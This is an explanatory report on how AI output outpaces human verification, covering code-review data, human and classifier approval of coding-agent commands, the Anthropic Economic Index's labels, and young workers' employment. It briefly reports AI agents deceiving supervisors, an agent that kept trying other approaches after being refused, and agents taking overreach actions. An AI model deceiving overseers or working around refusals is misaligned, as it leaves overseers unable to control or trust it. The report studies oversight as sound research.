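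A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than a worker, but it can afford to verify the output only when checking costs less than the firm is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "runaway risk zone". They expect firms to use AI for such work anyway, because the firm keeps the profit while other people bear much of the harm, and a firm that stops to check may fall behind its competitors. Early uses of AI, such as chat and short code snippets, largely avoided the problem because people could check the results in seconds.

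The model's central quantity is the measurability gap, the share of tasks cheap enough to automate minus the share people can afford to verify. The gap is only a rough guide to the danger, because the two shares may cover different tasks. If 60% of tasks are cheap enough to automate and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points. But the tasks that firms could automate and nobody could afford to verify might make up anywhere from 10% to 50% of the total.

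Catalini and colleagues assumed their cost formulas rather than deriving them from measurements. They support parts of their argument with other researchers' findings, including experiments in which AI agents deceived their supervisors. But their claim that checking can't speed up as fast as production rests mainly on the limits of human time and experience. The claim is also partly true by definition, because once a machine can do a check, such as running a test on a program, they count that check as production and only human work as verification.

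Catalini and colleagues also list developments that could narrow the gap, such as tools that make an AI agent's behaviour easier to inspect and simulated practice that trains reviewers faster. The model therefore explains why unchecked work could spread, but data are needed to establish whether it is spreading.

### A company that doubled its output

Software development provides the best data, because programmers' tools record each change and who reviewed it. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merge.

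*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Only part of this increase was due to AI, which multiplied a developer's output by an estimated 1.46 or so after allowing for changes that affected the whole company. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

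The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

Although these percentages fell, people reviewed more pull requests than before, but the increase did not keep pace with output. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number that a person reviewed therefore rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

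AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer. The AI-written pull requests drew more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

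The company studied by He and colleagues had unusually good conditions for AI, with many new projects and no limit on spending for the tools. They therefore regard its gain in output as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

### What stable revert rates show

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, even though people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because something went wrong. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly stable, falling from 91% to 85%.

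The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because AI reviews and automatic approvals had replaced some of the people who might have rejected a change. The revert rate is better evidence, because developers would probably have had to undo more changes if many had immediately broken the product. The figures therefore count against a sudden collapse in quality. They are also compatible with the view that much of the earlier human review had prevented few serious faults.

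However, a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and undoes the whole change. Programmers can instead repair the fault with another change. Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but security holes and hard-to-maintain code may take much longer to cause trouble.

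The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate is stable. If developers undo 2% of changes, they undo 20 a month when they make 1,000 and 62 when they make 3,100. And if fewer people read the code, fewer may notice its faults, so the revert rate could stay the same while quality fell.

### More code, few more releases

Pull requests measure work inside a company, not what reaches customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work through to release. It used data on more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the available kinds of AI tool, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and produced only 30% more releases.

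Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly overstates the gap, because only the commits figure includes agents that work without supervision. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases, since the agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

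Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains after the AI has written the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so neither substitutes well for the other. In a simple one-stage version of their model that gives both equal weight, doubling the AI's output without adding human effort raises final output by about 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%.

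Review is one of the human stages, along with testing, product decisions and launch preparation, and the study doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from review. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports a similar pattern in data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a company that automates building and testing software. Activity on unfinished features was very high, while the amount of work reaching the main version was flat or declining.

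Customers may also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but that total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. In either case, faster code review would do little to increase use.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

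People fall behind AI agents even when each decision takes only seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls users' declining attention to these requests "approval fatigue". Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported that users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%.

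A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 970 of 1,000 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one of the 30 dangerous ones. To tell these two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

In a test of this kind by Anthropic, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier caught 89%, according to Hyrax, a website that covers programming tools. People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures don't show how often the classifier stopped harmless work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default for most of its subscribers. But even if the true human rate were three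 times as high, people would still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

Some users give up on approving requests one by one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a short command may run a script whose contents the user never sees.

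Writing rules for an agent in advance doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own rules were less well protected than people who decided on each request as it came. Agents working under these rules took 148 actions that counted as overreach. In 133 of those cases, the rules told the agent to ask, and the user said yes. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One programmer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals.

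Another option is to let the agent work and check the result afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a system whose agent can use a web browser. In the first of three small studies, 12 people used it for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the agent's record of its steps long and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered.

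Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that sets out what the task requires and what the agent assumed. In the last study, also with 12 people, participants found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it shows that faster review isn't necessarily better.

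Experienced users seem to be moving towards this kind of oversight anyway. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which these users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. That could be a better use of their attention, or they may be interrupting because problems are already obvious.

### Where to spend limited review time

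Suppose an office produces 100 AI-written reports a week, ten of which contain a serious error. A careful check takes 40 minutes, so checking every report would take 67 hours, but the office has only 20 hours for review. If the reviewers spend 12 minutes on each report and catch 40% of the errors, they stop four faulty reports.

Reviewers could instead check the 30 riskiest reports carefully. If a careful check catches 80% of errors and seven of the ten faulty reports are among those 30, they catch between five and six. If only four are among them, they catch about three, and checking every report quickly would have been better. Review by risk therefore depends on how well someone can sort the work before reading it closely. With these figures, more than half of the faulty reports have to be in the risky group.

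Designers of AI agents usually sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether it can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system with three levels. The agent reads files without asking but logs it, notifies the user when it saves a draft email, and waits for approval before doing anything irreversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that sorting actions incorrectly either blocks safe ones or lets dangerous ones through.

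The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests that software could learn from users' habits which actions to approve automatically. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that users may repeatedly approve actions because they are tired or under pressure to finish, in which case the software would make those approvals permanent.

Tools can also save users' attention by asking for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask the user to approve a whole plan, or that interrupt only when an action would leave a sandbox, a closed area where the agent can do little harm. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But approving a plan doesn't protect against mistakes in carrying it out. The aquarium calculation could have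 followed a sensible plan and still used the wrong ticket price.

Some evidence supports varying the form of review with the task. Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied eight organisations that use generative AI and concluded that uniform oversight fails. Their framework links features of a task to the kind of oversight that organisations consider workable, but it doesn't show which kind lets the fewest errors through.

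Checking a sample takes much less work than checking everything and can reveal that a system is getting worse, but it is poor protection against rare disasters. If one report in 1,000 contains a disastrous error, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none of those reports. A reviewer would have to check about 3,000 reports to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise the error. Sampling suits work in which errors are fairly common, minor and easy to correct.

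Automatic tests aren't affected by fatigue, and they cost little to run once someone has written them. Software could compare every refund in the letter-writing office with the company's policy, but a test for whether a letter answers the customer's complaint would be much harder to write. Someone also has to update the tests when the policy changes. If AI writes both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the program will pass despite the error.

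AI reviewers can deal with less clearly defined faults, and they are cheap enough to check every output. Catalini and colleagues call using them a "tempting shortcut", because two systems trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten of 100 drafts are faulty and a second AI catches 80% of faults, whatever their cause. Two faulty drafts remain. If the second AI instead shares the first AI's misunderstanding in five of the ten, misses all five and catches 80% of the rest, six remain. Giving the second AI different information, such as the customer's account record, may therefore help more than using another model.

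Despite this objection, the classifier did better than people in Anthropic's test, letting through 116 dangerous commands while people let through 910. For routine requests to an agent, AI checking looks better than tired people clicking "approve", as long as other researchers can confirm the result. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed most of the code without an obvious fall in quality, but nobody measured how many faults the AI and human reviewers each caught.

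The most direct remedy is to pay for the time that careful review takes. That company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had in April 2026 to keep the load per reviewer at its early-2025 level. Tate and Yang want employers to budget for this work, and He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside output targets. This approach is expensive, and in the consultant's case a careful check uses up the entire saving. More time also won't help reviewers who lack the information to spot an error, or whose attention fades over a long day.

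An employer has more reason to pay for review if it has to pay for the errors. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports Catalini's view that the companies that profit will be those that understand and can underwrite the risks of AI output. If the consultant had to compensate clients for every faulty report, she could no longer treat the 110 minutes as someone else's problem. This incentive works only for harm that clients can discover and trace to her.

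### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The first thing to measure is total time per usable output, including prompting, review, rewriting and later repairs. Most studies stop too early to count the repairs. A company that counts pull requests records the time AI saves in writing code but not the weeks someone may later spend fixing it.

To test whether it still needs human reviewers, a software company could randomly assign changes to human review, AI review or both, starting with changes that are easy to undo. It could then record failures, security problems and repair work for at least a year. Suppose 2% of changes cause a failure after human review and 2.5% after AI review. To detect that difference reliably, the company would need about 14,000 changes in each group. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have filled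 two groups in four months.

For AI agents, independent researchers should repeat Anthropic's test with harmless commands mixed in, and report how many of the harmless commands people block and how many the classifiers block. They should also count the dangerous commands that both a person and a classifier miss, to show how much protection the two give together.

Testing Catalini and colleagues' prediction requires tracking how much time checking takes over several years. Researchers could time how long competent reviewers need to catch, say, 80% of the serious errors in the same kinds of report or program, repeating this each year with the latest AI systems and review tools. If output triples, the same staff can keep up as long as the checking time per item falls by two-thirds. If it doesn't fall at all, the employer needs three times as many hours of review or has to release more work that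 nobody has properly checked.

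## Can augmentation be told apart from replacement in practice?

An employer can count its reviewers and their hours, but outsiders usually don't see those figures, so they have little against which to check a company's claim that AI augments its staff. Anyone who wants to hold a company to that claim needs a way to tell automating jobs from assisting workers, even if, as Barnett and colleagues consider, the choice between the two is a false one.

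The best-known attempt to measure augmentation against replacement is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic classifies how people use its model, Claude. The index counts a use as augmentation when a person works through a task with the AI instead of handing the task over. It does not measure whether an employer then needs fewer people.

### Five kinds of conversation

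Anthropic has Claude sort a sample of conversations into five types, which *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) groups under two headings. The examples here come from the letter-writing office.

| Type | What the user does | Example | Anthropic's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task to complete with minimal back-and-forth | "Answer this complaint" | Automation |
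| Feedback loop | Automates a task and gives feedback as needed | "Answer this complaint", then "make it friendlier" | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | A clerk and Claude develop a difficult letter over several drafts | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | A clerk asks how refund law works | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | A clerk writes the letter and asks Claude to check it | Augmentation |

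The index covers two main ways of using Claude. Claude.ai is the chat product, where a person types messages and reads the replies. The application programming interface (API) lets a company's software send requests to Claude and pass on the answers, so nobody has to type.

| Data from | Claude.ai: augmentation | Claude.ai: automation | API: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 56% | 41% | – | – |
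| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 12% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | – | about 75% |
| February 2026 | up slightly | – | up slightly | down sharply |

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first report in the series, found 57% augmentation and 43% automation. In its *Economic primitives* report, Anthropic (2026) gives 56% and 41% for the same period and explains that some conversations fit none of the five types. Automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai in August 2025, after directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39%, but fell behind again within three months. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reports the February 2026 changes and attributes the small rise in augmentation on Claude.ai to more learning and validation. The latest report, from June 2026, gives no new overall split in its main text.

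### Why the split moves

Some of the measured shift towards automation may come from a change in the classifier. Appel and colleagues sorted the August 2025 conversations with a newer version of Claude. When they re-sorted them with the previous version, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. About 4% of conversations fitted no type, so augmentation would have been around 51%, and automation would probably not have overtaken it. They still found a significant rise in directive use with the older classifier.

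Automation fell by four percentage points in November, but Anthropic had also changed the classifier again, and the choice of classifier had changed the August figure by the same amount. Anthropic describes such effects as usually modest, but the shifts between reports are also modest.

Product design also affects how people work. Between August and November 2025, Claude.ai gained file creation, persistent memory and a way to customise workflows, which Anthropic thinks may have encouraged collaboration. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in Claude.ai and Cowork, its agent for general office work. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt, although people were asking for similar things.

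The 13-round conversation would probably count as augmentation and the one-prompt session as automation, even though the writer who sent one prompt might have spent the next hour rewriting the post, and the one who took 13 rounds might have been doing the work of two colleagues who had left. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. They still scored 0.26 points higher when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet model, so better models in Claude Code explain only part of the difference between the products.

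The mix of users matters because much of what people do on Claude.ai isn't work. In November 2025, work accounted for 46% of conversations, coursework for 19% and personal use for 35%. By February 2026, coursework had fallen to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use had risen to 42% as more casual users signed up. A student who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis raises the augmentation share as much as an accountant who asks about a tax rule. More than half of the conversations behind the Claude.ai figures are therefore weak evidence about anyone's job.

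People who joined at least six months earlier revise their work with Claude more often and delegate less than newer users do. People in countries where few people use Claude delegate more, even after Appel and colleagues allow for differences in their tasks. An influx of new users can therefore change the overall split even if no individual changes how they work.

The same thing can happen when programmers move from one product to another. Suppose Claude.ai has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are about coding. If 60% of the coding conversations and 35% of the others are automated, the automation share is 45%. If half of the coding conversations then move to Claude Code, the automation share of the remaining 800 falls to about 41%, although everyone delegates as much as before. Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, and that Claude Code makes up a large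 share of the API traffic Anthropic samples.

API records make collaboration hard to see. Each record contains one request and one response, with nothing to connect it to earlier exchanges, and Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests. If a programmer spends an hour revising code with Claude, the records look like many separate tasks. This may also explain the February 2026 figures, in which API automation fell sharply but augmentation rose only slightly. More of the records must have fitted neither category.

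### How one label reverses the result

*The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, April 2026) reported that 78.7% of observed AI interactions were augmentation. The paper used Anthropic's data but defined automation more narrowly. It counted only directive interactions (21.3%) as automation and classed feedback loops (32.5%) as augmentation. Anthropic classes feedback loops as automation, and by that definition the same data show 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation.

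Some feedback loops, in which a person responds to the AI's output and the AI tries again, can reasonably be counted as augmentation. A clerk who asks for a friendlier letter has read the draft and judged its tone, which is a form of revision. But a programmer who pastes an error message into the chat and waits for another attempt contributes very little. Telling these cases apart requires reading the conversation.

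The 32.5% is also surprisingly high, because subtracting directive conversations from Anthropic's automation totals leaves only 10% to 14% of Claude.ai conversations for feedback loops. Jadhav and Danve worked with usage patterns for 3,364 tasks, so the gap could arise if they gave rare tasks the same weight as common ones. They also write that Anthropic found about four times as much augmentation as automation, but the ratio in the first report was closer to four to three.

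Even with Anthropic's lower figures, counting feedback loops as augmentation would raise the augmentation share on Claude.ai in November 2025 from 52% to 65%. That is a bigger change than any between consecutive reports.

### What the logs leave out

Even if researchers agreed on the labels, they would not know what happens after Claude replies. Suppose software at the letter-writing office sends each of the day's 200 complaints to Claude through the API and receives a draft. Anthropic would see the same 200 directive requests whether ten clerks rework the drafts, three reviewers approve them, or nobody reads them.

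A person can hand over work and still be in charge of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A label based on the number of exchanges doesn't capture who made which decisions.

Anthropic also builds the index from its own customers' conversations and uses its own model, Claude, to classify them. Claude's users may not resemble people who use other AI systems, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI's effect on jobs. For some newer measures, such as task complexity, Anthropic compared Claude's classifications with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and it claims only that the measures are directionally accurate. Anthropic publishes the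 totals for each task, so outsiders can regroup the categories, as Jadhav and Danve did, but they can't read the conversations to check the classifications.

Since April 2026 Anthropic has also surveyed users about their jobs and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage. Those with the highest share of automated sessions were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and their chances of finding a new job, and were more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. If automation in the index meant replacement, one would expect these people to be the most worried.

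But enthusiasts may delegate more, as Anthropic acknowledges. About 30% of respondents also worked in computing or mathematics. Respondents were answering about themselves, and a manager who automates a task may correctly expect to benefit while the assistant who used to do it does not. Over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

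### Customer service at two companies

Customer service is a good test because AI can either advise a human representative or answer the customer itself. Anthropic finds many customer-service tasks in its API data, such as support for payment and billing problems, and therefore ranks customer service representatives among the workers most exposed to automation. To learn how this affects them, we need to know who does the task at each company, who decides what the customer receives, and how many people the company employs.

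In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a software company, at the same call centre that Agrawal and colleagues discuss. An AI tool suggested replies, but the agents still did the task and decided what to send. They resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with the tool. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

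This is clear evidence that the tool augmented the agents' performance, but the researchers did not design the study to measure the effect on employment or wages. If customers bring the same number of problems, a 15% gain lets 87 agents do the work of 100. The company could dismiss 13 agents, stop replacing those who leave, or offer support to more customers. The tool had also learned from conversations in which the best agents solved problems, so it spread skills that used to set those agents apart.

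Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let AI answer customers directly. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers resolved their requests in under two minutes, down from 11. In those chats, the AI did the task and decided what to say, unless the customer asked for a person.

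The figure of 700 is Klarna's estimate of the work, not a count of people who lost their jobs. Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside firms, so agents could lose work without Klarna dismissing anyone, and a figure for Klarna's own staff would not include them.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It started with a small pilot of flexible remote work and kept its AI assistant, although accounts often describe the episode as the company rehiring the staff it had replaced. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 853 full-time agents, more than before the change of course. The case is evidence that Klarna automated too far for some customers,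 but it doesn't show that employment returned to its earlier level.

If both companies had used Claude, their API records could have looked alike. In each case, software sends a customer's message to the model and gets a reply. At the first company, an agent then decides whether to use the reply, while at Klarna it goes straight to the customer. Anthropic would probably classify both requests as directive, and so as automation, because its data wouldn't include the agent's decision.

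### Replacement without layoffs

Counting layoffs would not reliably distinguish augmentation from replacement. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. A Hungarian news article, Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), gives the numbers. Only two companies had eliminated a role and put someone out of work because of automation. Two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, while ten had hired people because of it, mostly to introduce AI and provide technical support.

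Contractors fared worst. Nine companies had cut back on them, including customer-service staff, developers and lawyers, and one financial company had let go well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. Qubit points out that companies had already written precise descriptions of such tasks so that they could outsource them, which makes the tasks easier to hand to AI. As at Klarna, a company that cut only contractors could truthfully say that it had dismissed none of its employees.

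Six AI start-ups guessed that without AI they would have needed four times as many employees on average. The companies weren't a random sample, and nobody can observe how many people they would have hired. Founders may also exaggerate such figures, since a small team makes a company look efficient.

Hiring records are better evidence than such guesses. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August 2026, the AI agents that employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

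Junior staff also made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires, falling from 27% in early 2025 to 9% later, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Total technical hiring still grew, so the number of juniors hired may have fallen less than their share. For example, 27% of 100 hires and 9% of 300 hires are both 27 people.

In an April 2026 survey, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Their answers link the change to AI more directly than the timing alone does. But Anthropic makes the AI it was studying and had tripled in size within a year, so its experience may not carry over to an ordinary employer. At such a company, AI can augment existing workers while reducing the number of job openings.

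### Data that would connect use to employment

Headcount has to be read alongside a record of how much work there was and a comparison with similar workplaces that don't use AI. Suppose an office had ten clerks and sent 200 letters a day. Two years after adopting AI, it has eight clerks and sends 400, while similar offices without AI have grown to 15 clerks and 300 letters. The best estimate is that the office has seven fewer jobs than it would have had without AI. Counting only its own clerks would give a loss of two jobs, and going by output per clerk could give twelve, since sending 400 letters by the old method would take 20 clerks.

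Records of AI use should cover what happens to the output after the conversation ends. A company that uses AI to draft letters, for example, could save each draft next to the version it sent, and record how long a clerk spent on the letter and who approved it. These records would distinguish clerks who rewrite the drafts from those who pass them on unchanged, and both from a system that replies without human involvement.

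To show whether AI had replaced workers, employment records would need to include contractors, agency staff and vacancies the company chose not to fill. Recording pay by level of experience would show whether AI had made workers' skills more valuable or only made the workers faster. Data on whole occupations can't show whether a particular employer is augmenting or replacing its workers. TechInformed, for example, reports that Anthropic economists found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and tentative signs of slower hiring of young workers.

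Companies could introduce AI to customer-service sites at different times, choosing the order at random. Some sites would get a system that makes suggestions to agents, and others would get one that answers customers directly. Comparing teams within one site would be less reliable, because a team with AI might take over work from a team without it, making the second team's job losses look unrelated to AI. The comparison should run for at least two years, because an employer that cuts jobs by not replacing people who leave shrinks slowly.

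A national statistics office could link AI companies' usage records to employers' payrolls under existing confidentiality rules and publish only totals. Anthropic could take a smaller step by surveying the same users every year about their job, pay and team size. It would have to keep contacting people who stopped using Claude, because some may have stopped when they lost the job they used it for.

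## Does augmentation protect jobs and skills?

An employer can use AI to augment its experienced staff and still stop hiring beginners. If that happens widely, young people lose jobs first, and years later employers may run short of people who know the work well enough to check it. Researchers have much better data on jobs than on skills.

### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The data cover the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed the work is to language models. For each age group, it then compares how employment in the five occupation groups has changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

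Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread displacement.

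The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This matches what companies told Anthropic's interviewers about replacing workers without layoffs. Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, though ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares.

Comparing age groups helps rule out some other causes. If customers wanted less software, for example, experienced programmers would probably suffer too. But the comparison can't rule out causes that mainly affect beginners, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

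Two of their own checks weaken the result. One allows for how many people in each occupation have degrees, which shrinks the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to nine. Education could be a separate cause, since the pandemic disrupted schools and universities. It could also be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

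The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, about two points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. Results from the two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where most readers would expect AI to matter, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration.

### Whether augmenting uses made a difference

The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to augment it. This is the most direct evidence that augmentation protects jobs, but it relies on the Anthropic Economic Index's labels, which are subject to the difficulties of classifying conversations described earlier.

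The 2026 update repeats the test with newer usage data. It estimates how employment changed in occupations with more of each kind of use, holding the other kind and overall use constant. The figures below show the change in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of use.

| Age group | Automating use, early 2025 data | Automating use, later data | Augmenting use, early 2025 data | Augmenting use, later data |
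|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | −8.4% | +1.6% (could be chance) | −1.0% (could be chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | −4.1% | +1.0% (could be chance) | −0.2% (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8% (could be chance) | −0.8% (could be chance) | +2.4% | +2.4% |

Automating use is still linked to fewer young workers, but augmenting use is still linked to more jobs only for older workers, and that link is small. For people in their early twenties, the best estimate is that augmenting use makes no difference. An employer's promise to augment its staff may therefore benefit the staff it already has.

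Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces written knowledge and complements knowledge gained through practice. Experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on practical knowledge, even after controlling for education. Young workers did worse in occupations that rely on written knowledge, but that pattern is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education.

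### The explanation from remote work

Working from home spread at about the same time as generative AI and in many of the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that studies of AI exposure have partly measured the effect of remote work.

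The proposed mechanism is plausible. A firm hires a beginner partly for what she will be able to do later. If she works from home, her manager has to supervise her over video calls and she learns less from colleagues, so she costs more to train and takes longer to become useful. Experienced people lose less by working from home, so the firm hires them instead.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with data on 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, high exposure to either (two standard deviations above low) predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from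 zero. They also found that firms and regions that actually advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations.

The timing partly supports them. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. But the earlier fall doesn't explain the later one. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose sharply during the pandemic, and by November 2022 it was back to roughly its 2018–2019 level relative to other occupations. It then fell another 17 or 18 points.

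Allowing for remote work in the ADP data reduces the gap for young workers only from about 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at occupations that people can't do from home, including some that are fairly exposed to AI, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Among these, young workers' employment still grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations, which remote work can't easily explain.

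The two teams measure different things. Lambert and Schindler study the junior share of hiring, which can fall even if no junior loses an opportunity. If a firm hires 30 juniors among 100 new people one year and 30 among 120 the next, its junior share falls from 30% to 25%. The payroll study counts young employees, but it defines beginners by age, so it treats a 24-year-old with five years' experience as one. Lambert and Schindler say their findings concern only the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025, and do not rule out large effects of AI.

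In their main comparisons, neither team observes which firms use AI. Both infer AI's effect from differences between occupations, and since AI and remote work affect many of the same occupations, their estimates depend heavily on the few where the two don't overlap. Deming thinks the two causes may also work together, because remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks that people could hand over digitally, which made those tasks easier to give to a machine. If so, the decline can't be cleanly divided between them.

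### What graduate unemployment can show

EPI's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. It reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young workers both with and without degrees. If AI were shutting young people out of work, one might expect unemployment to rise mainly among graduates, who are more likely than other young workers to have jobs exposed to AI.

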